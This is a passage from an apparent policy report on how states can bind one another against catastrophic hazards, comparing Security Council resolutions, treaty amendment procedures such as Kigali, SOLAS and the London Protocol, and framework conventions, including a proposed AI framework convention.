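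The Security Council is the only body that can bind nearly every state at short notice. UN members must carry out its decisions, and it can act against any threat to international peace. It usually uses this power to address a particular country or conflict. In April 2004, less than three months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad, the Council used it more broadly in Resolution 1540, which ordered all states to deny support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to adopt and enforce laws against such activity, and to control the related materials. These are general rules with no end date, like those of a treaty, but states had no chance to ratify or refuse them.

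Under the resolution, a committee of the Council reviews national reports and helps to match states that need assistance with those that offer it, but it cannot carry out inspections or impose penalties. Several governments also objected to a council of fifteen states legislating for the rest, so using this method often would probably meet resistance.

The veto is a more serious limit on what the Security Council can do. All five permanent members could accept Resolution 1540, partly because it targeted terrorists and traffickers and did not restrict the members' own arsenals. A resolution restricting an activity in which one of them leads would be much harder to pass. The Council is therefore a promising route for hazards that come from private groups or from states without a powerful protector, but a very poor one when controlling the hazard depends on an unwilling permanent member.

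### Why states rarely reopen successful treaties

*Treaty Stasis* (Israel 2014) disputes the view that the reliance on resolutions and informal agreements is a failure of treaty-making. Brian Israel was then a lawyer at the US State Department, though he wrote in a personal capacity. He argues that as a treaty ages, new technologies raise more questions that its text does not answer, yet states become less likely to change it. He limits this claim to successful treaties, meaning those around which states organise their expectations in some field.

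Israel explains the paradox by noting that negotiators of a new treaty have no working system to damage, whereas an established treaty has many parties, and national laws and other agreements depend on it. Political changes may also have left some parties unable to ratify even the existing text again. If diplomats reopen the treaty for a small technical repair, some states can hold up the repair while they try to renegotiate other provisions. If only some parties accept the result, states end up under different rules in a field that used to have one set.

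States also have less need to run these risks once a good framework exists. Its general principles narrow the acceptable answers to a new question, and governments can settle the details through declarations, bilateral agreements or discussions between their lawyers about how the old rules apply. Israel argues that the risks of reopening a treaty and these substitutes together produce "treaty stasis", a long period without new multilateral treaties. He regards this as a possible sign of health.

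His main example is space law. Between 1967 and 1975, states opened for signature the Outer Space Treaty and three further agreements on rescuing astronauts, liability for damage and registering space objects. A fifth, the Moon Agreement of 1979, had only 13 parties by 2014, none of them among the most active space-faring states. Since 1979, the legal subcommittee of the UN's outer space committee has relied on non-binding texts.

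One of these dealt with remote sensing, the observation of the Earth from satellites, which was politically divisive in its early years. The subcommittee drafted a set of principles, and the General Assembly adopted them unanimously in 1986. Israel considers the principles better than a treaty because they provided a global consensus at a crucial moment, while a treaty would have gathered ratifications piecemeal. National space agencies later built on the principles with an informal charter on using satellites to manage disasters.

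His other example is removing space debris, by capturing dead satellites or fragments and either bringing them down or moving them to a higher orbit out of the way. Some diplomats and scholars want a treaty on this, but Israel argues that the existing rules on ownership, control and liability already allow a state with the technology to agree terms with the states that have rights in the object, and protect any third state that suffers damage. An amendment to the Outer Space Treaty would have needed acceptance by 52 of its 103 parties at the time.

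The debris example is the less convincing of the two because it was a forecast. A bilateral agreement requires an identifiable and willing owner, so it offers little for fragments of unknown origin or for satellites whose owners do not want a rival to approach them. Tian's *Legal Aspects of Active Debris Removal (ADR)* lists among the questions that need answers whether states have any duty to remove debris and whether one state may remove another's. Radi argues in *Clearing up the Space Junk* (2023) that the space treaties mainly protect human activities and do not address protection of the environment for its own sake, and reports that about 23,000 pieces of debris larger than a softball were in orbit in 2021. Israel explains well why the treaty text has stayed the same, but that explanation does not establish that the problem is under control.

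He also gives two exceptions to his argument. First, drafters can prevent stasis by putting the details most likely to change into annexes, as in the conventions on endangered species and on pollution from ships. Second, he does not expect stasis where existing treaties offer no acceptable way to deal with a new development, because states then want something that departs from the basic rules. Civilian SRM and advanced AI look closer to the second exception than to remote sensing, since no widely accepted treaty supplies basic rules whose details states could fill in.

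Israel raises the possibility that powerful states are comfortable with stasis because they can enforce their own reading of open principles. He observes, however, that the states most comfortable with it are those that rely most on the framework and would lose most if it broke down. In space, the powerful states and the most reliant states are largely the same, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

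### How treaties become obsolete

Delaying a treaty change can also leave the law outdated or unclear. Crootof argues in *Jurisprudential space junk*, a 2019 chapter, that treaties written for a specific technology can become obsolete. For example, Smith explains in *New Technologies and Old Treaties* that two road traffic conventions require every vehicle to have a driver able to control it while it is moving, and that it is uncertain how this applies to automated vehicles. Interpreters can consider whether a computer counts as a driver, but a manufacturer or regulator would want more certainty. The parties to the later convention eventually added an article on automated driving, which took effect in 2022.

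A rule can also lose its practical value when circumstances change. The Outer Space Treaty requires consultation before an activity that could harmfully interfere with others' activities. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, this requirement was written on the assumption that operators would have time to talk, but automated systems now change satellites' orbits in a split second.

State practice sometimes changes the law without any new text. In *Change Without Consent*, Crootof (2016) examined treaties whose provisions no longer match what states do, even though other states accept the conduct as lawful, and argued that custom can modify treaties in this way. For a catastrophic hazard, this could help or harm, because practice can extend a prohibition or erode it, and the states with the most practice will often be the ones carrying out the dangerous activity.

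Israel and Crootof disagree less than they appear to, since Israel's argument depends on treaties that set out general principles and Crootof's chapter concerns treaties tied to a technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which deals mainly with domestic law, also warns against technology-specific rules, because every new technology arrives in an existing legal system. This advice applies only partly to treaties, since a domestic court can extend an old rule to a new technology and enforce its ruling, while an unwilling state can often avoid an international court. A technology-specific treaty may therefore be worth the risk of becoming obsolete if it creates a body that can apply and update it.

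### When to stop interpreting and seek new law

An argument about interpretation can continue for as long as the opponents of a new rule want it to, so an analyst needs a stopping point. Four questions provide one:

1. Does the present text cover the activity in words that lawyers for an unwilling pivotal state would have to take seriously?
2. Have the pivotal states accepted that reading, or would they join a consensus on it?
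3. Does an existing body have the mandate and the access to detect a breach?
4. Could someone act on a breach before the harm became irreversible?

If the answer to the first question is no, states need a new binding rule, unless custom or a Security Council resolution can supply one. If only the second answer is no, the reading is still useful in diplomacy and perhaps in court, but nobody should rely on it to control the hazard. If the rule is sound but monitoring or response fails, as with biological weapons, the new law can be limited to those functions. The last two questions matter less where a single breach would do limited harm, which helps explain why non-binding principles were enough for remote sensing.

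The second question needs a deadline, such as the next regular conference of the parties. A failed attempt puts a pivotal state's objection on the record, and after the *Whaling* judgment that objection counts heavily against any claim that the parties have agreed. Opponents may also present a proposal for new law as an admission that the old law does not apply. Drafters can guard against this by stating in the new text that it leaves existing obligations intact. The customary duty to prevent harm then continues to apply while states negotiate, including to states that never join the resulting agreement.

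## Amending an existing treaty: procedures, thresholds and results

States that need a new binding rule can often add it to an existing treaty. Some amendments took effect about six months after adoption, while others were still not in force ten years after. Much of the difference comes from the treaty's amendment clause, which sets how many parties must accept a change and whether a party's silence counts as acceptance.

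### The default rules

Where a treaty has no amendment clause, or an incomplete one, Articles 39 to 41 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties apply. A state that proposes an amendment for all the parties must notify every state that has consented to the treaty. Each can take part in deciding what to do about the proposal and in negotiating the text, so supporters of a change cannot exclude a party they expect to obstruct it.

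Because an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, one treaty can end up with two sets of obligations. Suppose states A and B accept an amendment banning a dangerous activity, and C refuses. The ban then binds A and B toward each other, but C can continue the activity, and the original text still governs C's relations with both. If D joins the treaty later, the amended text governs its relations with A and B, and the original text governs its relations with C, unless D states a different intention.

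In an extradition treaty, this split is mostly a nuisance, because each pair of states can apply whichever version they share. In a treaty on a catastrophic hazard, the split defeats the purpose of the amendment if C is a pivotal state.

Article 41 lets a smaller group of parties change a treaty among themselves. The legal commentary *Article 41. Agreements to modify multilateral treaties* explains that states do this because amending a treaty with many parties is extremely difficult and sometimes seems impossible, or because they want higher standards than the other parties will accept. A group of states with dangerous laboratories could use this rule to agree to inspections of one another, but not to inspect states outside the group.

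Most major treaties replace at least some of these defaults with rules of their own, and the replacements vary a great deal.

### Extending the ozone treaty to gases that do not harm ozone

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 is probably the best example of states extending an old treaty to a new problem. The Montreal Protocol had phased out many of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and manufacturers of refrigerators and air conditioners had replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the treaty's staff, HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year in 2016, and without the amendment emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050.

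Several governments, including those of India and Saudi Arabia, had argued that HFCs belonged under the climate treaties. The legal answer was that the 1985 ozone convention, the Protocol's parent treaty, obliges parties to protect health and the environment from harmful effects, including those of climate changes that affect the ozone layer. This link is fairly indirect, but no court had to accept it, because the parties to a treaty can agree to extend it beyond its original purpose, which interpreters cannot do on their own.

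The practical link was stronger. The Protocol had created much of the demand for HFCs, and governments could regulate them through the same companies, import licences and national ozone offices. The Secretariat also argues that the Protocol's method of limiting production and consumption suited these gases better than the climate treaties' focus on emissions. Even so, the negotiations took seven years and ended after an all-night session on 15 October 2016.

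The amendment then entered into force quickly because its drafters had set a low threshold. Its text, in the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), refers to the amendment procedure of the 1985 convention, which normally requires two-thirds of a protocol's parties to accept a change before it enters into force. The Montreal Protocol's parties have usually required only 20 acceptances, and they did so again at Kigali. The twentieth acceptance came on 17 November 2017, 13 months after adoption, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025). The amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019, the earliest date its text allowed. According to the same list, two-thirds of the present membership had not accepted until May 2022, so the lower threshold saved more than three years.

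It also meant that the amendment entered into force without some of the most important states. The first twenty to accept included Mali, the Marshall Islands, Germany and the United Kingdom, but China and India did not accept until 2021, and the United States not until October 2022. The risk proved reasonable, since the early joiners set the rules and the large producers followed. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had accepted, according to the allAfrica news report *Rwanda*. The 22 still outside included Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Ukraine.

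States had several reasons to join. Developed countries have until 2036 to make their final cuts, most developing countries have until 2045, and a second group of developing countries, including India and the Gulf states, has until 2047. The Protocol's Multilateral Fund helps developing countries pay for the change and has approved US$174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 of them. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties agreed on US$695 million for the fund's work in 2027 to 2029, although the Ozone Secretariat reports that US$335 million of this was unspent money carried over. From 2033, parties must also stop trading HFCs with states outside the amendment.

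Manufacturers already had substitutes for many uses, and some large American producers supported the phase-down because they hoped to sell the replacements. Congress passed a law cutting HFCs in December 2020, almost two years before the United States ratified the amendment. Therefore, not all American reductions can be attributed to the treaty.

The Ozone Secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets. These figures rely on what governments report. At the November 2026 meeting, scientific advisers presented evidence of a continuing gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a very potent gas, and the amount in the atmosphere. Most of the world has joined the amendment, but the evidence on compliance is less complete.

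### Slow ratification of widely supported amendments

The 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material faced little open opposition but still took nearly eleven years to enter into force. The original convention, adopted in 1979, mainly protected nuclear material moving between countries. The amendment also requires parties to protect civilian nuclear facilities and material in domestic use, storage or transport, and to criminalize sabotage of nuclear facilities. This closed an obvious gap, since a terrorist could attack a power station or steal material from a laboratory without crossing a border.

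The parties adopted the amendment by consensus on 8 July 2005. To enter into force, it needed acceptance by two-thirds of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the convention's depositary, received the last acceptance required in April 2016, and the amendment entered into force on 8 May 2016.

The delay arose partly because the number of acceptances required kept rising. The convention had a little over 110 parties in 2005, so about 75 acceptances would have been enough. By 2016 it had 152 parties, and the number required had risen to 102. Every state that joined the convention without also accepting the amendment made the threshold harder to reach. Many governments also had to change their criminal law before they could accept the amendment. The United States, which had pushed for the amendment, finished ratifying it only in July 2015, after Congress passed the necessary legislation.

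Nuclear security summits between 2010 and 2016 helped ratification by giving leaders a public occasion to promise it and report on it. An amendment with a high threshold may need a similar campaign, even when nobody objects to its content. Membership remained split after the nuclear amendment entered into force. More than twenty parties to the convention had still not accepted it in 2025, and they remain bound only by the older, narrower text.

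A high acceptance threshold can delay an amendment until the obligations it contains have almost expired, as happened with the Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol. The Protocol's first set of emission targets for developed countries ran to the end of 2012. On 8 December 2012 the parties adopted a second set, covering 2013 to 2020. The amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties, or 144 of 192. The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, received the 144th acceptance on 2 October 2020. After the required ninety days, the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed.

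The delay did less damage than one would expect from the dates, because the European Union and several other parties had written their targets into domestic law and carried them out without waiting for the amendment to take effect. The more serious weakness was that Japan, Russia and New Zealand took on no targets for the second period. Canada had announced its withdrawal from the Protocol a year earlier, and the United States had never joined. China and India were parties, but the Protocol set no emission targets for developing countries. A quicker procedure would have made the targets binding sooner on the states that accepted them, but it would not have brought in any of the other states.

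### A ban still waiting for acceptances

The London Protocol of 1996 controls the dumping of waste at sea. In the 2000s, scientists and companies became interested in fertilizing the ocean with iron or other nutrients so that plankton would grow and absorb carbon dioxide. The parties to the Protocol and to the older London Convention responded in 2008 with a non-binding resolution under which they should allow ocean fertilization only for legitimate scientific research. In 2010 they added a framework for assessing research proposals.

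On 18 October 2013 the Protocol's parties went further and adopted a binding amendment on marine geoengineering, meaning deliberate manipulation of natural processes in the sea that could cause serious harm. Parties would have to prohibit placing matter in the sea for any technique listed in a new annex, unless the annex allows them to issue a permit. So far the annex lists only ocean fertilization, and it allows permits only for research. The amendment was designed to keep up with new technology by letting the parties add other techniques.

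The amendment has not yet entered into force. According to MarineLink's *Marine Geo-engineering to be Regulated*, it will do so 60 days after two-thirds of the parties have accepted it. The Protocol had 43 parties in 2013, so 29 acceptances would have been enough then. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency that serves as the treaty's secretariat, reports in its summary *46th Consultative Meeting of Contracting Parties to the London Convention* (2024) that the Protocol had 55 parties by late 2024. That raised the number of acceptances needed to 37.

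In August 2026, *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* in the Dutch government's treaty database listed nine acceptances. The United Kingdom accepted first, in 2016, followed by Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Estonia, Germany, Australia, Denmark and Croatia. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* lists the same nine states. At the average rate since 2013, the amendment would reach 37 acceptances more than fifty years after its adoption.

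The reasons are not fully clear, even to the parties, who set up a group in 2024 to find out why states were not ratifying. States get very little in return for ratifying, since the amendment comes with no dedicated fund or trade restriction and no industry gains from it. The 2008 resolution may also have reduced the pressure to ratify, because governments that supported restraint already had a text to point to. After their 2025 meeting, the parties said in IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering* that they had developed a work plan to increase ratifications.

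Another amendment to the same treaty has been nearly as slow. In 2009 the parties voted to let countries export carbon dioxide for burial under another state's seabed, but by late 2024 only twelve had accepted the change. *Amendment to Article 6 of the 1996 Protocol*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists more acceptances since then, including those of France and Japan in late 2025. In 2019 the parties worked around the delay by allowing willing states to apply the amendment provisionally, and by late 2024 nine governments had declared that they would. Provisional application works well for a permission, because an exporting state and an importing state can go ahead without the others, but it is much less useful for a ban, which has to apply to states that do not want it.

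For now, control of marine geoengineering depends mainly on guidance. In their 2013 London Protocol resolution, the parties reaffirmed that the 2008 and 2010 resolutions would continue to apply until the amendment takes effect. In October 2026 they adopted new assessment frameworks for research into ocean fertilization, adding alkaline substances to seawater, and sinking plant material (PortNews, *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods*, 2026). These frameworks help a regulator who wants to examine a project properly. But a government would not breach the amendment by allowing a commercial project, and private companies are already active in the field.

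### Changing a list without ratification

Parties can act much faster when a treaty lets them change a technical list. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one of the most demanding procedures for amending its main text. A majority of all parties must vote in favour, none may vote against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify. Its schedules of chemicals are much easier to change, because a recommendation from the convention's Executive Council takes effect for every party unless one objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails.

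The parties first used this procedure to add chemicals after the 2018 novichok attack in England. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two families of nerve agents in October 2018. Russia criticised their proposal and offered its own list. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020. The process took about 20 months, and the changes bound all 193 parties without another round of parliamentary approval.

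The procedure helped because it denied Russia a final veto, which gave Russia a reason to bargain over the list. The content was also easier to accept than a new prohibition, because the convention's general ban already covered these agents as weapons and very few states had any legitimate use for them.

The Montreal Protocol has a similar shortcut, called an adjustment, which lets the parties tighten the timetable for phasing out a chemical already on the Protocol's lists. They try to reach consensus first, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries voting. The new timetable takes effect six months after the depositary notifies the parties, and no party can opt out. In September 2007, the parties brought forward the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, an earlier group of substitutes, and the change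 took effect in May 2008.

An adjustment cannot add a new chemical, so HFCs needed a full amendment. It also does not bind a party that never accepted the amendment listing the chemical. If the parties speed up the HFC phase-down, the new timetable will bind only the 176 that have joined the Kigali Amendment. States drafting a treaty on a fast-moving technology could therefore save a great deal of time by including a broad category in the original text and leaving the details to a list.

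### Tacit acceptance

Shipping treaties use tacit acceptance most heavily, partly because explicit acceptance had worked badly. Under the 1960 ship-safety convention (SOLAS), an amendment could enter into force only after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it. The parties adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none had entered into force when they replaced the convention in 1974.

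Under the 1974 version, changes to most of the technical rules no longer need express acceptance and take effect unless enough parties object. Once IMO's safety committee or a conference of the parties has adopted a change by a two-thirds majority, the parties normally have two years to object, though they can agree on a period as short as one year. The change fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the objection period ends. A state that objected in time is not bound, so states can still withhold their consent.

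SOLAS had dealt with accidents such as fires and sinkings, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the parties used this procedure to extend it to terrorism. In December 2002 a conference adopted rules to protect ships and ports, including security plans, trained officers and controls on access. The rules took effect on 1 July 2004, less than 19 months later. Governments were unusually alarmed at the time, so the procedure probably does not fully explain the speed. Ports could also inspect and turn away ships that did not comply, which made opting out expensive for any state with a large fleet.

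The tonnage rule gives a few states a great deal of influence. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's fleet, so they could come close to blocking a change on their own. Drafters of a treaty on another hazard could similarly weight objections by each state's share of the dangerous activity. This would reassure the states with the largest shares, but it would also help them block restrictions aimed at them.

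Tacit acceptance has spread to other treaties, and the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations bound every member that did not reject them in time. But tacit acceptance begins only after states have adopted an amendment, so determined opponents try to block adoption. In April 2025, IMO members approved a plan to amend MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, to limit and price ships' greenhouse gas emissions. A two-thirds majority of the parties voting could have adopted it that October. According to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), the United States led the opposition and threatened to retaliate against countries that supported the plan, and the meeting adjourned without a decision.

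When the members met again in April 2026, they left the draft unchanged but agreed to consider new proposals. By 20 November there were five sets of proposals, including the original, according to PortNews' *COP31 fails to agree climate pact as IMO resumes shipping emissions talks* (2026). The committee could decide in early December or postpone again. Israel had warned that opening a treaty invites states to renegotiate more than the original change, and in this case states reopened negotiations before the first agreement had become law.

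### The failed attempt to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, sets general duties for states with civilian nuclear power stations. Its parties report on what they have done and question one another's reports at regular meetings, but the convention has no inspections or penalties. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, many governments wanted stronger rules. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed amending the article on design and construction to require that power stations be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, long-term contamination outside the site. Existing plants would also have had to meet this aim, as far as their operators could reasonably upgrade them.

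The proposal could proceed without unanimous support. In April 2014 a review meeting voted by a two-thirds majority to send it to a diplomatic conference. If the conference failed to reach consensus, it could adopt the proposal by a vote of two-thirds of all parties. Three-quarters of the parties would then have had to ratify it.

The United States and Russia were among the opponents. Upgrading old reactors was likely to be expensive, and critics also argued against amending the convention at all because ratification would take years and leave parties under different safety standards. Switzerland and its supporters could perhaps have forced a vote, but they would have gained little from an amendment that the countries with the most reactors refused to join.

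On 9 February 2015 the conference unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. It includes most of what Switzerland had sought for new power stations, and asks states to assess existing ones regularly and make reasonably practicable improvements in good time. The declaration is not binding, but it applied to all the parties from the first day, and they agreed to cover it in their regular reports. Giving up a binding amendment also mattered less than it would have under a stricter treaty, because the convention could not enforce its binding duties either. The European Union had already put a similar safety objective into binding law for its members in July 2014.

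### How long each change took

The dates below run from adoption to entry into force. They leave out the negotiations, which for Kigali took much longer than the ratifications.

| Change | What it needed after adoption | Adopted | In force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok agents added to the chemical weapons schedules | No ratification | November 2019 | June 2020 | 0.5 |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment on hydrochlorofluorocarbons | No ratification | September 2007 | May 2008 | 0.6 |
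| SOLAS rules on ship and port security | Too few objections to block it | December 2002 | July 2004 | 1.6 |
| Kigali Amendment | 20 acceptances | October 2016 | January 2019 | 2.2 |
| Doha Amendment | Three-quarters of parties (144) | December 2012 | December 2020 | 8.1 |
| Nuclear-material amendment | Two-thirds of parties (102 by 2016) | July 2005 | May 2016 | 10.8 |
| London Protocol amendment on marine geoengineering | Two-thirds of parties (37 on the 2024 membership) | October 2013 | Not in force; nine acceptances by August 2026 | More than 13 |
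| Swiss proposal on nuclear safety | Three-quarters of parties | Never adopted | None | None |

These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so averages would mean little. Still, the changes that avoided a two-thirds or three-quarters threshold all took less than two and a half years, while those that faced one took at least eight. The subject matter explains some of this gap, because states tend to allow light procedures only for matters they consider technical. The two versions of SOLAS offer better evidence, since the subject and most of the governments stayed the same while the rule changed.

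### Why some extensions worked

A light procedure explains how quickly an amendment enters into force better than it explains which states join. The low threshold allowed the Kigali Amendment to enter into force in 2019, but it gave China, India and the United States no reason to join. The fund, the later deadlines for developing countries, the coming trade ban and the available substitutes probably did more to persuade states, though nobody can measure their separate effects because they were all present at once. Neither the London Protocol amendment nor the nuclear-material amendment had any of these advantages. The nuclear-material amendment did succeed, but only slowly and with leaders pressing one another at summits.

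The measures that supported the Kigali Amendment may not work for other hazards. A fund can help poorer states comply, but it would do little to persuade a wealthy state that sees a strategic advantage in the dangerous activity. Trade restrictions work only if there is a product that inspectors can identify at a border. Substitutes let an industry keep selling while it changes, but some hazardous activities have no safer version that would give their developers the same benefit.

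Drafters have more control over slow acceptance. They can set a fixed number of ratifications, as the Kigali Amendment does, so that the target does not rise as the treaty gains members. They can also ask states that join the treaty later to accept the amendment at the same time. These terms must be written into the amendment or the parent treaty before adoption, and a parent treaty with a rigid amendment clause may not allow them.

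It is harder to judge in advance whether a proposal stretches a treaty's mandate too far. Kigali succeeded despite a weak legal link because the existing institutions already dealt with the same industry. The London Protocol is a more difficult case. In 2024 its parties gave priority to two techniques for removing carbon dioxide and two for reflecting sunlight, which were brightening clouds over the sea and covering the water with reflective material. The frameworks they adopted in October 2026 cover only the carbon techniques. Scientific uncertainty may explain the omission, but a treaty about putting matter into the sea also fits poorly with a technique that sprays salt into the air. In 2025 the parties were still working out how their existing rules apply to marine geoengineering.

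## Writing a new treaty: forms, timelines and results

When no existing treaty comes close enough to covering a hazard, or when its amendment clause gives opponents too much power, states can write a new one. After the Chernobyl disaster, they wrote two in five months. The latest agreement on the high seas took about 21 years from the first working group to entry into force. The form of a treaty explains some of this difference, but how much it requires of its parties probably explains more.

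### Two treaties in five months

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn neighbouring countries. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station detected radioactive contamination that had come from outside the plant, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening.

Government experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August 1986 and drafted two conventions, which the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted on 26 September. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered into force a month later, and the second convention, on emergency assistance, followed in February 1987.

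The disaster gave governments an obvious reason to act, and the Soviet Union had little standing to object to a duty to warn others. The agency already had the staff, the meeting rooms and nearly all the relevant states as members. It had also published non-binding guidelines on emergency assistance and on sharing information in 1984 and 1985, so the experts had a starting point. Each convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force.

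The conventions also required very little of states. A state that has an accident must tell the agency and the states that may be affected, but it largely judges for itself whether the release is serious enough to report. A state asked for help must promptly decide whether it can provide any, and it may refuse. Neither convention regulates reactor design or allows inspections. States did not adopt a convention with rules on building and running power stations until 1994, when they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

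A weakness of the notification duty became clear in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced the likely source to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no state reported one. The amounts were too small to endanger people in the rest of Europe, so there may have been no duty to report. But even if there was, nobody had the power to inspect the suspected site. States that want a treaty within months of a disaster can probably get duties to warn and cooperate, but they are unlikely to get verification that quickly unless they have prepared the text beforehand.

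### An agreement under the Law of the Sea Convention

The high seas and the deep seabed, which make up nearly two-thirds of the ocean, lie outside any state's jurisdiction. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention contains little about protecting the species that live there. In 2004 the UN General Assembly set up a working group to consider whether the law had gaps. *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making* (Kravik, 2021) describes how the talks developed.

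In 2011 the states agreed on a package of four subjects: genetic material from marine organisms, protected areas and similar measures, environmental impact assessments, and help for developing countries. They did not agree on the form. The European Union and the developing countries wanted a binding agreement, which the United States, Japan, Canada, Iceland and Russia opposed. In 2015 the United States, Japan and Russia still preferred the term "an international instrument", which could have meant a non-binding text. The majority continued to insist on a binding agreement, and the working group decided by consensus to recommend one.

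A negotiating conference opened in 2018 and adopted the agreement in June 2023, after the pandemic delayed it by about two years. Russia distanced itself from the consensus. The sixtieth ratification came in September 2025, and the agreement entered into force on 17 January 2026. States had spent 11 years deciding whether the text should be binding, longer than the conference and ratification took combined.

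Building on an older convention saved the drafters some work, because they could rely on its definitions, its division of the ocean into zones and its procedures for settling disputes. They also avoided a common drawback of protocols. Villalobos and Maas note that most protocols are open only to parties to the parent treaty, but that some implementing agreements admit other states. The high-seas agreement does, so the United States could sign it in 2023 without having joined the Law of the Sea Convention. The United States had not ratified the agreement when it took effect.

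The conference could have adopted the text by a two-thirds vote if consensus had failed. Similarly, if the parties to the agreement cannot reach consensus on a protected area, three-quarters of those voting can create it. A party that objects in time on certain grounds can opt out. But no area gained protection in January 2026, because the parties had not yet met to choose one.

### Framework conventions and protocols

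States that agree that a problem exists but not on how to solve it often adopt a framework convention. According to *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool* (Matz-Lück, 2009), the convention itself normally sets out the regime's objectives, some broad commitments and a system of governance. States may negotiate protocols to it at the same time or later. The usual alternative is a "piecemeal" treaty, which deals with one part of a problem and makes no provision for further agreements.

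The broad commitments bind the parties as soon as the convention enters into force, even if they only require parties to "take measures" or develop policies. The convention usually also creates a conference of the parties and a secretariat, so the next round of talks does not need a new forum.

Villalobos and Maas see several advantages in this method. States on opposite sides of a dispute can join the same convention because its initial obligations are modest. A single convention can keep related problems within one set of institutions. States can also wait for better science before they settle the details, whereas a specific treaty written under pressure may lock in a poor rule for decades. The option to wait matters most for a new technology, whose dangers are hard to foresee while it is still easy to control. However, the technology may be much harder to control by the time the protocol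 is ready.

Matz-Lück warns that the framework convention method is not inherently easier or more flexible, because every protocol is subject to the ordinary law of treaties. Villalobos and Maas also report her argument that states choose a framework convention when they are already deadlocked. Signing the convention does not resolve the disagreement, so the negotiators of the first detailed protocol must deal with it.

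The record is mixed. Villalobos and Maas compare when each protocol and its parent convention entered into force. The table adds the year states adopted each protocol.

| Parent convention | Protocol or agreement | Adopted | In force | Time since the parent entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (in force 1988) | Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 1989 | About four months |
| Climate change (in force 1994) | Kyoto Protocol | 1997 | 2005 | 11 years |
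| Climate change (in force 1994) | Paris Agreement | 2015 | 2016 | 22 years |
| Biological diversity (in force 1993) | Cartagena Protocol on the safe handling of modified organisms | 2000 | 2003 | 10 years |
| Biological diversity (in force 1993) | Nagoya Protocol on access to genetic resources | 2010 | 2014 | 21 years |

These intervals make the method look slower than it was. States adopted the Kyoto Protocol less than four years after the climate convention took effect. Most of the delay came afterwards, because the protocol had to be ratified by developed countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. When the United States refused to join, the others had to wait for Russia. The 22 years before the Paris Agreement include the whole period when Kyoto was the main instrument, and the Nagoya Protocol deals with a different subject from Cartagena.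 The ozone figure, however, makes the method look faster than it was. States signed the Montreal Protocol two and a half years after the ozone convention, before the convention itself was in force.

The ozone case still shows that a framework convention need not cause a long delay. When countries adopted the ozone convention in 1985, they already expected to negotiate a protocol on the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole that same year. The climate negotiators had no comparable agreement on what should come next.

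The more serious objection, which Villalobos and Maas raise, is that some governments may treat the minimum set by a vague duty as a ceiling and put off urgent action, even though ambitious governments remain free to do more. They cite research that partly blames slow emissions cuts on the climate convention's lack of concrete obligations. It is hard to know how much difference firmer duties would have made. The United States opposed binding targets in 1992, so the realistic alternative may have been a stricter treaty without the largest emitter of the time.

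A hybrid convention can limit the damage by setting specific duties on the points already agreed and leaving the rest to protocols. The 1989 Basel Convention, for example, set detailed rules for moving hazardous waste between countries but left liability for later. States adopted a liability protocol in 1999, but a quarter of a century later it still had too few ratifications to enter into force. The convention could control shipments throughout that time because its main rules did not depend on the protocol.

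In their proposal for a framework convention on AI, Villalobos and Maas suggest another remedy, which drafters could also use for other hazards. The parent treaty would list the protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps with a deadline for each. This would prevent prolonged argument over the agenda, but it could not force the parties to agree on the content, and they could easily meet a legal duty to negotiate just by attending the talks.

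### The value and cost of negotiating together

A permanent conference of the parties also changes how states bargain. Meyer (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, argues that by committing to one, each state gives up some freedom to choose its negotiating partners, but gains assurance that the others cannot easily exclude it from the next agreement.

Meyer illustrates the benefit with a trade in which a developing country accepts stronger patent protection now, in exchange for a rich country's promise to cut farm subsidies in a later agreement. The developing country has no good way to enforce that promise if the two subjects belong to separate treaties. But if one body handles both by consensus, the developing country can block the subsidy agreement until it includes the promised cuts, and can hold up other business as well. Both sides can therefore risk larger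 concessions at the start. The arrangement also reassures states whose power is declining, because they keep their seat in the body.

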